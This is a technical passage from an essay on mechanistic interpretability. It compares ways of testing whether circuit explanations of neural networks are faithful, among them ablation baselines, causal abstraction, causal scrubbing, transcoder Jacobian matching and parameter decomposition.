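A score of 87% is also hard to interpret without knowing how well the network would do with nothing left intact. Recent papers therefore measure a circuit against an "empty" one, in which every part is ablated. In 2026, for instance, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty)),

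where *m* is the average logit difference. The formula has the same form as loss recovered, so 0 means no better than the empty circuit and 1 means a match with the model.

The score depends heavily on *m*(empty). In the John and Mary example, *m* is 3.10 for the circuit and 3.56 for the model. If the empty circuit favours neither name, *m*(empty) is 0 and the score is 87%. If the replacement activations still contain enough information for the empty circuit to favour the right name by 2, the score falls to 71%, and if it favours that name by 3, the score is 18%. If the replacements instead come from a sentence in which the other name is correct, and the empty circuit favours the wrong name by 3.56, the score rises to 94%. A circuit that favours neither name would score 50% against this last baseline and zero against the first.

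These figures keep the circuit's own result fixed to isolate the effect of the baseline, but in practice a different ablation would usually change both. In the sports model, the baseline varied widely with the type of ablation. When Miller and colleagues ablated the entire model using average activations, it was right about 33% of the time, as if guessing among three sports. When they used activations from a prompt about a different sport, it was never right, because those activations pushed it towards a particular wrong answer.

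### How the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. They demonstrate this with tiny networks built directly from a program, without training, so the correct mechanism is known in advance. One network reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". The only useful information that one of its connections carries is each letter's position in the string.

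Whether a connection that carries position information belongs in the circuit depends on how one ablates it. Positions are the same for every string, so replacing the connection's activation with one from another string preserves the position information, and the connection can be left out of the circuit. Replacing the activation with zeros removes that information, so the connection has to be included.

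An earlier study of automatic circuit discovery had run into this problem. It judged three search algorithms against the connections needed under ablation with zeros, although the algorithms themselves used activations from other inputs or approximated doing so. None of them fully recovered the supposedly correct circuit. After Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to fit the algorithms' ablation and adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

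The same ambiguity affects the John and Mary task. Before GPT-2 small can choose "Mary" over "John", it has to determine that the next word should be a name. Wang and colleagues' averages preserve this information, so the circuit does not have to supply it. Zeros, or averages over a broad sample of ordinary text, would remove it. The term "mean ablation" is therefore an incomplete description of an experiment unless we also know what the average was taken over.

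One reply to Miller and colleagues is that this doesn't make the scores arbitrary, because different ablations suit different questions. Researchers can replace activations with zeros to study what it would take to reproduce the whole behaviour from scratch, or with averages over similar sentences to study how the model picks one name, given that it is about to output a name. A score is then informative as long as researchers report the ablation with it. Miller and colleagues largely agree, since they recommend that researchers describe their procedure precisely and consider which task they expect the circuit to perform.

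I think this reply is right about zeros and averages, but it does not settle everything.

A circuit described as a set of edges should be tested by ablating edges, whatever question the researchers have in mind. It is often harder to say which question other choices answer, such as whether to replace an activation with an average or with its value on a single other sentence. Two scores obtained with different ablations cannot be compared, even if both papers describe their methods fully.

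### Comparing methods on a benchmark

In practice, researchers have responded by fixing the choices and comparing methods under the same conditions. *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), does this for four tasks: the John and Mary task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It pairs each prompt with a fixed set of altered prompts and ablates by substituting activations from them.

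Most of the methods they compare rank a network's edges by importance. Ablating each edge and measuring the change in *m* does this directly, but takes a separate run for every edge. Attribution patching approximates the change in *m* with fewer runs. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which *m* changes as the activation starts to move. The approximation can fail when that rate changes as the activation moves further. Suppose *m* equals the activation up to a value of 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. If ablation takes the activation from 3 to 0, *m* falls by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

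Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov addressed this in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several steps between the two inputs. In the example, the gradients at five equally spaced steps (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0) are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.2, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives an estimated effect of 0.6, which is still too low but much closer than zero.

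Mueller and colleagues also split faithfulness into two scores, because researchers had used the word for two aims. One score measures how well a method finds parts that improve performance. The other measures how closely the method's circuits match the full model, including the parts that lower performance, such as the Negative Name Movers. For the second score, they build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and calculate the normalised faithfulness *f* of each. The score is the area between the curve of *f* against size and the line *f* = 1, so zero is best.

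On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75 and Hanna and colleagues' method scored 0.03. The method scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the same task in three newer models. It had the best results overall but did less well on harder tasks, scoring 0.22 on difficult science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The kind of ablation also mattered. Attribution patching scored 0.03 on GPT-2 small when it used the same kind as the benchmark, and 0.29 when it used averages.

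A score near zero is weaker evidence that small circuits are faithful than it may seem, because large circuits determine most of the area. Half of it comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges. If a method's circuits were useless at every size up to 2% of the edges and perfect from 5% upwards, the method would still score about 0.03.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, to check whether methods ranked its edges above the others. On this test, a perfect score is 1 and guessing would average 0.5. Hanna and colleagues' method scored 0.71, slightly below ordinary attribution patching at 0.73. Ablating edges one at a time scored only 0.28, although it had the best score on GPT-2 small. The low score may be partly because the researchers used fewer examples for that method, which is slow. Still, a method can find circuits that match a model's outputs well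 without being good at identifying the right edges.

The benchmark has stayed open to new entries. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that teams improved circuit scores by combining several methods and by filtering out parts whose contribution was unstable.

### Circuits made of neurons

An attention head in GPT-2 small has nearly 200,000 weights, so a circuit made of heads leaves a lot of detail unexplained. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits made of individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs.

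Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness. This depended on a more efficient way of ranking neurons than integrated gradients, and on using the activations inside the MLPs. Circuits built from these activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLPs' outputs. When they also tested the connections between neurons, about 100,000 connections gave a score of just over 80%. The circuit is therefore much larger when the claim includes how its parts interact. The researchers acknowledge that even 200 neurons are too many for a person to interpret easily.

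Their tests of neurons left attention running, whereas Wang and colleagues had ablated attention heads and left the MLPs running. Each circuit is sufficient only with the help of the parts left running.

Arora and colleagues also report near-perfect completeness, but they define it differently. They ablate the whole circuit and check that the rest of the network does no better than the empty circuit. In Wang and colleagues' terms, this tests only the case where *K* is the entire circuit. It would expose a second mechanism that could do the task by itself, but not the kind of mismatch that Wang and colleagues found by searching for damaging subsets.

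### Training a network to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead of the search method. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network easier to analyze. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted their training data equally well.

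One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, each a single weight. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark. A circuit for counting nested brackets is smaller, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, although Gao and colleagues simplified it by hand.

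They tested these circuits by fixing everything else at its average over all the training data. This is more demanding than Wang and colleagues' average over sentences with the same structure, because it also removes information that all the prompts for a task share. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string, and the prompts come in pairs that share the variable's name and differ only in its type. If the replacement activations come from the other prompt in the pair, the ablation doesn't remove the name, so the circuit can leave out the part that copies it. In early experiments, this kind of ablation made good scores easier to get but produced less satisfying circuits.

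OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the quotation-mark circuit as sufficient, because it still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and necessary, because the model fails without it. "Sufficient" here means reaching a fixed loss of 0.15 on the task, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer, rather than matching the full model's probabilities. After removing the other nodes, the researchers also rescaled and shifted the circuit's logits because its confidence was often badly off. They were unsure whether this was justified in general. The result is good evidence that the model uses these parts for the task, but weaker evidence that they reproduce its behaviour exactly.

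A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one by one, unlike those in ordinary models. The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to catch up with the most capable systems. The team has begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between the two sets of activations, so that a circuit in the sparse model might help explain the ordinary one.

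They also do not consider their own test conclusive. An average is only one of the values an activation can take, and when they replaced supposedly irrelevant activations with values drawn at random from the training data, it was much harder for the circuits to pass. They think researchers will need some form of causal scrubbing to be fully confident, because it also checks whether activations that an explanation treats as equivalent can be swapped without changing the output.

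## Faithful as responding to interventions in the same way

One network might add three numbers by computing *a* + *b* first, and another by computing *b* + *c* first. Both always give the right total, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them. The difference appears only when someone changes the intermediate sum inside each network. Many researchers therefore want an explanation to predict the effects of such changes as well as the network's ordinary outputs.

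Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, turned this idea into a general theory. They wanted to distinguish simple algorithms that faithfully interpret a network from "just-so" stories with no connection to its internal workings. Neural networks are unusually well suited to this kind of research because researchers can measure and change any activation exactly, whereas nobody can set the state of the weather or an economy at will.

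Ablation only removes information. In causal abstraction, researchers insert different information and check whether the network gives a particular new answer. This can show what a part of the network represents as well as whether it matters.

### Swapping in a variable

Here, an algorithm is a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones, and a map matches the variables to parts of the network. Researchers test the match with interchange interventions, which give a variable the value it takes on a different input. The base is the input the network is processing, and the source is the input that supplies the new value.

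Suppose somebody claims that a network computes *a* + *b*, stores the result in a particular group of neurons, and then adds *c*. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the test works like this:

1. Run the network on the base. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on the source and record the activations of the group of neurons. If the claim is right, they represent 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on the base again, but replace the group's activations with the recorded ones.
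4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

If the output is still 6, the neurons seem to have no effect on the answer. If it is 15, they may already hold the whole total. But an output of 12 does not prove the claim, because neurons that held *b* + *c* would also give 12 here (1 + 11). This happens because every number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base. The source (4, 5, 7) would be a better choice because it separates the two possibilities. If the original claim is right, the output will still be 12, but neurons that held *b* + *c* would give 13.

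Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts. On a yes-or-no task, guessing could score about 50%. In the strict sense, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network only if every swap produces the output the algorithm predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how a Llama model reasons about concepts that repeat in cycles, requires this for every pair in a chosen dataset. Even a perfect score therefore depends on which pairs were chosen.

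Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the general condition as

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*)).

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps *i* to the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation means that intervening on the network and then translating its state gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

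*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not say where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own set of neurons, with no overlap between sets.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. The subject sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the relation in the first pair (same or different) matches the relation in the second. A simple algorithm for this task has one variable for whether the first two objects are the same and another for whether the last two are, and it outputs whether these variables match.

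In a small hand-built network, the numbers *x*₁ to *x*₄ represent the objects. Two neurons compute ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Both neurons are zero if the first two objects are the same, and otherwise one of them is positive. The first variable therefore corresponds to these two neurons, and its value is "same" when both are zero. If the base has two matching pairs, copying these neurons' activations from a source whose first two objects differ should change the answer from yes to no.

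### Variables spread over several neurons

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Researchers first had to guess which neurons matched which variable, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that wrong guesses could make them miss real structure. A network can also spread a variable over neurons that carry other information.

Suppose two neurons have activations *u* and *v*, and the network represents *a* + *b* as 0.6*u* + 0.8*v* and *c* as −0.8*u* + 0.6*v*. Later layers add these two quantities. The activations are −0.6 and 4.2 on the base input (1, 2, 3), and 0.6 and 10.8 on the source input (4, 5, 6). Copying only the first neuron from the source gives an output of 5.76, and copying only the second gives 15.24. Changing *a* + *b* to its source value of 9 while keeping *c* at 3 gives 12, but this requires setting both activations to new values, 3 and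 9.

Distributed alignment search finds such combinations by training. It rotates the activation vector, replaces some of the new coordinates with those from the source, rotates the vector back, and lets the rest of the network run. Training adjusts the rotation so that the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers who studied a trained network for the same-or-different task could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons, but succeeded after rotating the activation vector.

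### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced a more sweeping test in *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022. In an interchange test, researchers choose a variable and predict how the output should change. In causal scrubbing, they instead replace activations with those from other inputs where, according to their hypothesis about the network, doing so should not affect its behaviour.

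For the network that adds three numbers, the method would work like this:

1. Write down which parts matter and what each one depends on. For example, one group of neurons depends only on *a* + *b*, another depends only on *c*, and the remaining neurons do not matter.
2. Choose an input, such as (1, 2, 3).
3. For each part, pick a random input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. The first group could take its activations from (0, 3, 8), since 0 + 3 is also 3, and the second could take them from (7, 5, 3). The remaining neurons could take theirs from any input at all.
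4. Make all the replacements at once. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 6.
5. Repeat this for many inputs and random choices, and measure how much of the network's performance survives.

Redwood's researchers used the percentage of loss recovered as their score, as others do for sparse autoencoders. A hypothesis that treats every detail of the input as relevant everywhere can score 100%, because it permits no exchanges between different inputs. The score therefore means little unless the hypothesis specifies which details of the input are irrelevant to each part.

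The researchers tried the method on two models. One classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A sequence is balanced if it has equally many opening and closing parentheses and every closing parenthesis matches an earlier opening one. "())(" meets the first condition but not the second. If an explanation said that different parts of the network check these conditions, scrubbing would test whether each part's activations were interchangeable between sequences with the same result on its check.

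The other is a small language model that performs induction, which means predicting that a token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the text. In both cases, the researchers used causal scrubbing to refine their account of the algorithm. The method suits this purpose because a low score shows that a simple explanation, even a plausible one, leaves something out.

A test can also be too demanding to be informative. If every explanation scores zero, researchers cannot use the test to tell which one is closest to the truth. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by one of the researchers behind OpenAI's sparse models, reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of. It recommends moving to stronger tests as methods improve.

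### Two circuits with the same outputs

Interventions can help researchers choose between explanations that match a network's outputs equally well. A toy experiment from 2026 compared several subcircuits of a small network. Two of them, numbers 34 and 44, matched the full network equally well, even on noisy inputs and inputs outside the normal range.

The researchers then changed activations inside each subcircuit and made the same changes in the full network. If a subcircuit is faithful to the network's inner workings, its output should change in the same way as the network's. With values from the normal range, subcircuit 34 followed the network slightly more closely than subcircuit 44. Extreme values were less helpful because most subcircuits passed, probably because the neurons' response levels off there and different subcircuits then behave the same.

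They also changed neurons that only the full network has. If a subcircuit explains the behaviour, these neurons should not matter much. Setting them to values from the normal range had little effect, so both subcircuits passed, but every subcircuit, including these two, failed when the values were extreme.

Subcircuit 34 did better overall, but the researchers did not think the gap was large enough to settle the question. They had also assumed that each neuron in a subcircuit corresponds to the same neuron in the full network, a natural assumption that might be wrong.

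It is unclear how much the failure under extreme values should count against the subcircuits. A claim that some neurons are irrelevant on ordinary inputs can be true even if forcing them to values they never normally take changes the output. But anyone relying on the subcircuit after a hardware fault needs a stronger claim. The researchers also note that rounding disturbs neurons outside a circuit, although these disturbances are usually much smaller than the extreme values they tested.

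### A map that fits almost anything

The neurons in this toy network came with an obvious map, but in most research somebody has to find one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They proved that one can then map any algorithm for a task onto any network, as long as five conditions hold:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
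- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations, so no information about the input gets lost.
- In every layer, for each possible output there is some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each of the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

These conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second almost surely holds before training for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They acknowledge that the third can fail in theory, but think that language models can produce nearly all outputs in practice.

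A swap combines some coordinates from the base with others from the source, and the combination usually doesn't match any real input. An unrestricted map can send it back to any activation, including one that gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In effect, the map can contain a lookup table for every swap. Every algorithm that gives the right answers could therefore get a perfect score, so we can't use that score to tell which algorithm the network uses.

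The theorem only proves that such a map exists. To test whether training could find one, Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiments on the same-or-different task with a three-layer network. With rotations, two plausible algorithms became much harder to find in the third layer. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

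A third algorithm, which copied the first object and then computed the answer in a single step, scored about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers think their non-linear map was too small for it. Training therefore didn't find a suitable map for every algorithm, even though the theorem guarantees that one exists.

They also tested Pythia language models on the John and Mary task. Their algorithm chooses the answer using a variable for whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained Pythia models of every size. These models had random weights and could not do the task, so the map must have supplied the missing computation.

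The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored close to 100% throughout training, even before that point. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to 100% only when the model was fully trained. This pattern is some reason to trust linear maps more, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formalize that intuition.

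### Restricting the map

Geiger, Harding and Icard replied that the problem resembles an old philosophical one raised by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object can count as running almost any program. They therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. They do not think a complicated map is always illegitimate. If swaps through the map reliably produce the predicted results, researchers can control the network in that way, and Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to call this implementation even when the map is unrestricted.

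They do think such an implementation may explain very little. People usually want an explanation to help them predict what a network will do on inputs they haven't tried. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and we explain this by saying she uses a general same-or-different algorithm. We should then expect her to tell whether two arrows match, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, she may have been using something narrower. Similarly, a map that works only for the examples used to find it doesn't help us predict what the network will do on other inputs.

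Sutter and colleagues found evidence for this view in their own experiments. Non-linear maps trained on one set of names had low accuracy on different names, but they did work on new examples with familiar names. Testing on held-out data is therefore not enough to detect a map that performs the computation itself. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in ways that the proposed algorithm should be able to handle. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite a study in which researchers located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would do on variants of a task, such as one with prices in another currency.

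The most common restriction is that the map must be linear. This restriction is plausible because later layers can easily read information that earlier layers store linearly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also requires that the maps do not magnify any vector.

However, a linear map may miss information that a network stores in another way. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which a symbol's position determines the size of its representation and the symbol's identity determines the direction. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is good reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, researchers have to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

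### Linear maps can mislead too

Linear maps can also give misleading results. Suppose a layer of the adding network holds two numbers, the finished total *T* and a leftover copy of *c*. Later layers output *T* and ignore *c*. Because *T* − *c* equals *a* + *b*, a linear map can make it look as though the layer holds *a* + *b* and the network has yet to add *c*.

On the base input (1, 2, 3), the layer holds *T* = 6 and *c* = 3, so *T* − *c* is 3. On the source input (4, 5, 6), *T* − *c* is 15 − 6 = 9. Replacing 3 with 9 while keeping *c* at 3 changes *T* to 12, as the claim predicts. This happens for every pair of inputs, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. Yet the network has already finished adding by this layer, perhaps in a different order. A rotation of the two numbers would fail this test, because the required map must also stretch the space.

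Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found similar cases in language models. A parasite feature joins a direction that distinguishes between inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. To demonstrate one, they invented a false rule of English in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so that "the woman next to the counter" would be followed by "are". A competent model has no reason to use this rule, but its activations distinguish men from women, and some direction in them affects whether it outputs "is" or "are". A linear map can connect the two, so that swapping in a feminine subject makes a plural verb more likely. They found such a map in Pythia 1B.

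Their other example is a rule that people might expect a model to use. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it may have a variable for the 1 that carries from the units to the tens. If so, replacing this variable with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had not found the variable with rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found it by adding a linear transformation of only two coordinates after the rotation.

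They then removed these two coordinates from the model's activations. Its accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1%. So the coordinates could control the carry without being necessary for addition. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model does not normally use them, since other parts might compensate for the loss, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. The model may represent the carry somewhere else, perhaps non-linearly.

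The researchers also plotted the model's output at different points in the two-dimensional space. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce the corresponding verbs. For the two parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. A plot like this can reveal a suspicious map even when its interchange intervention accuracy is high.

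## Faithful as the same mechanism, not only the same outputs

Insertion sort puts one item at a time in its place, while merge sort orders short lists and merges them into longer ones. Both return the same sorted list. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses sorting to explain a worry about transcoders. Researchers train a transcoder to reproduce a layer's outputs, but it may compute them differently. Olah calls a transcoder mechanistically faithful if it computes the outputs in the same way as the layer. One that doesn't may match the layer on its training data but not on new inputs.

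Olah, by then at Anthropic, thought he had underrated this problem when researchers began to use transcoders in 2024. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder is meant to describe how the network computes something, and that description can be false even if every feature is readable and the errors are small.

A transcoder's mechanism can differ only so much from the network's, because each transcoder replaces a single step of the network. Two sorting programs that had to hold the same data in memory after every step would probably be the same program. But Olah's toy model shows that a transcoder can still get the mechanism wrong within one step.

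### A feature for one data point

The toy network takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values. It does this exactly, with two neurons for each number:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

For *x* = −3, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 3. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this network on lists in which each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. When training penalized using many features at once, the transcoder learned almost exactly the network's own two features for each number.

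He then repeated one data point, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder grew a new feature, which adds

*p* · ReLU(*λ*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) − *b*)

to the output. With *λ* = 1 and *b* = 2, for example, the feature is 1 on *p* and produces the correct output by itself. On (1, 0, 0, …) it is zero. The ordinary features for the first three numbers also shifted, so that they no longer responded to *p*. The transcoder had memorised *p*, although the network treats it like any other input.

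Memorising *p* lowers the transcoder's loss only if *p* is common in the data and the loss penalises active features. The ordinary solution needs three active features for *p*, while the memorising solution needs only one. If the penalty is *β* per active feature and *p* makes up a fraction *f* of the data, memorising *p* reduces the average penalty by about 2*βf* per input. This rough calculation fits the results of Olah, who varied both *β* and *f* and found that their product determined whether the memorising feature appeared.

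Language models probably memorise some text, and if they do, a faithful transcoder should have features that memorise it too. The output on *p* doesn't show whether a memorising feature is faithful or a mistake, because both versions of the transcoder get *p* right.

### Matching the Jacobian

The difference shows up when the input changes slightly. If the first number in *p* rises from 1 to 1.01, only the first output of the network rises. In the transcoder, the memorising feature responds to the sum of the three numbers, so all three outputs rise. The Jacobian records these sensitivities in a matrix, with one entry for the effect of each input on each output. For the first three numbers, the two Jacobians at *p* are

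| | Network | Memorising transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second output | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third output | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

if *λ* is 1 and the other features stay off. Six entries differ by 1, so the sum of the squared differences is 6.

Olah added a penalty for this mismatch to the transcoder's training. Calculating whole Jacobians would take a lot of computation in a large model, so he multiplied both matrices by a random vector and compared the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. The memorising feature disappeared, but the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

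A transcoder might also learn to get around the sparsity penalty. A feature with large weights and a strongly negative bias can be barely active, and so add little to some sparsity penalties, while contributing a lot to the Jacobian. Olah reduced this risk with a penalty closer to a count of active features.

He also doubts that an exact match is desirable. Networks seem to store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, which is called superposition. Suppose one active feature uses ten neurons that also help represent other features. Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong pattern for the active feature and nine weak ones for the others. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would also have to copy the weak patterns, which he regards as side effects of superposition.

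Olah calls the note "very preliminary" and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's informal remarks at a lab meeting. The toy model shows that a transcoder can be unfaithful in this way, but not how often this happens with transcoders of language models.

Larger experiments provide some evidence that a transcoder can have low error but only moderately match the features that produced the output. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests transcoders on a model whose true features are known. Their normalised error was only 0.01, but the average cosine similarity between the vectors they learned and the true ones was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. Sparse autoencoders had a lower average similarity of 0.465.

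*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures how well the Jacobians of six transcoders align with those of the MLPs they imitate in Google's Gemma 3 models. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a sparse selection of the model's own neurons. Almost all of the transcoders' alignment there came from features that resembled single neurons, and very little came from the other features, which are the reason for training a transcoder. This result is less worrying if Olah is right that part of the Jacobian is not worth matching.

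Interventions on the original model, like those of Ameisen and colleagues, are a partial check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers replaced a feature for Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The features came from a transcoder, but the answer came from the original model, so predictions from a transcoder that misdescribed the computation would tend to fail. The result is good evidence for the features involved in that prompt, but weaker evidence about features that nobody has changed.

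### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition also avoids a substitute with a different mechanism, because it doesn't train a substitute. It splits the network's own weights into simple parts that add up to the original weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) developed a version of this method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* after finding that an earlier version required too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the earlier version trained components as large as the whole network and kept only the few most important ones active on each input. The newer version uses smaller parts and learns to predict which ones are needed for each input.

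Each part of a weight matrix *W* is the product of two vectors. It looks for one direction in the input and writes one direction to the output:

*W* = *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + … + *Δ*,

where *Δ* is whatever the parts have missed. The sum alone does not determine the parts. The two-by-two identity matrix, which leaves both of its inputs unchanged, can be split into one part that copies the first input and another that copies the second. It is equally the sum of a part that handles the average of the two inputs and a part that handles their difference. Something else has to decide between these.

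Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore add three requirements. As few parts as possible should matter on any one input, each part should be simple, and it should be possible to ablate any combination of the parts that don't matter. They call this last requirement mechanistic faithfulness.

They justify this requirement with an example of a spurious decomposition. For each training input, someone could invent a part that produces the right output, label it important for that input and unimportant for all others, and then add a final part that makes the sum come out right. This decomposition gets a perfect score if researchers test each input with all the unimportant parts switched off, but it is only a lookup table that could be built without looking inside the network. It fails once some of the unimportant parts can stay on, because the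 parts made for other inputs then interfere. The requirement therefore rules out a much larger version of the memorisation Olah describes.

In training, a separate network gives each part an importance *g* between 0 and 1 on the current input. The part then runs at strength

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*, with *r* anywhere between 0 and 1.

An important part, with *g* = 1, always runs at full strength, while a part with *g* = 0 can run at any strength and the output should hardly change. Checking every combination is impossible, so Bushnaq and colleagues try random values of *r* and also search for the values that change the output the most. This search is the main advance on the earlier method.

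They applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts were in use, and an average of 205 were active at each token. The table shows the loss when different parts run without the remainder *Δ*. The last column shows how much of the original training computation would be needed to reach the same loss.

| Parts running | Loss | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
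| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The parts add up to nearly the whole model, but the small set that the method identifies as important for each input reproduces a much weaker model. The method gave a lower loss than transcoders with standard training for the same number of active parts. This clear advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objectives, though the transcoders did worse when tested on an objective they weren't trained on.

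In the hardest test, a deliberate search for damaging ablations, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. So ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can severely damage the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues expect to do better, but they do not want complete robustness. An adversary with enough freedom can add up tiny effects from circuits that hardly matter, and a description that included all of these would be much longer. They suggest requiring enough robustness to cover the ablations and edits that people would realistically make. They consider a description that omits the nearly idle circuits mostly, but not completely, mechanistically faithful.

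Their decomposition does have advantages over a transcoder. It works on attention layers, where a single part often spans several heads. Any combination of parts also gives weights that the original architecture could have. They even edited one part by hand to change which emoticons the model predicts. However, they explain particular behaviours with attribution graphs, which cannot compute an output without the original model. A complete explanation would have to describe how the parts interact at the network's non-linear steps, and they have only preliminary results on this.

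In their announcement on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers judge the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. The discussion there leaves open whether the approach can yet separate two circuits that are both active on almost every token. In theory it should, because separating them would lower the training loss, but training may not find that solution in practice.

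### Matching every intermediate step

Parameter decomposition compares an explanation with the network's weights, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare it with the activations. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to a model, over a distribution of inputs, to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the model's. Behavioural faithfulness, as they use the term, requires only that the outputs match.

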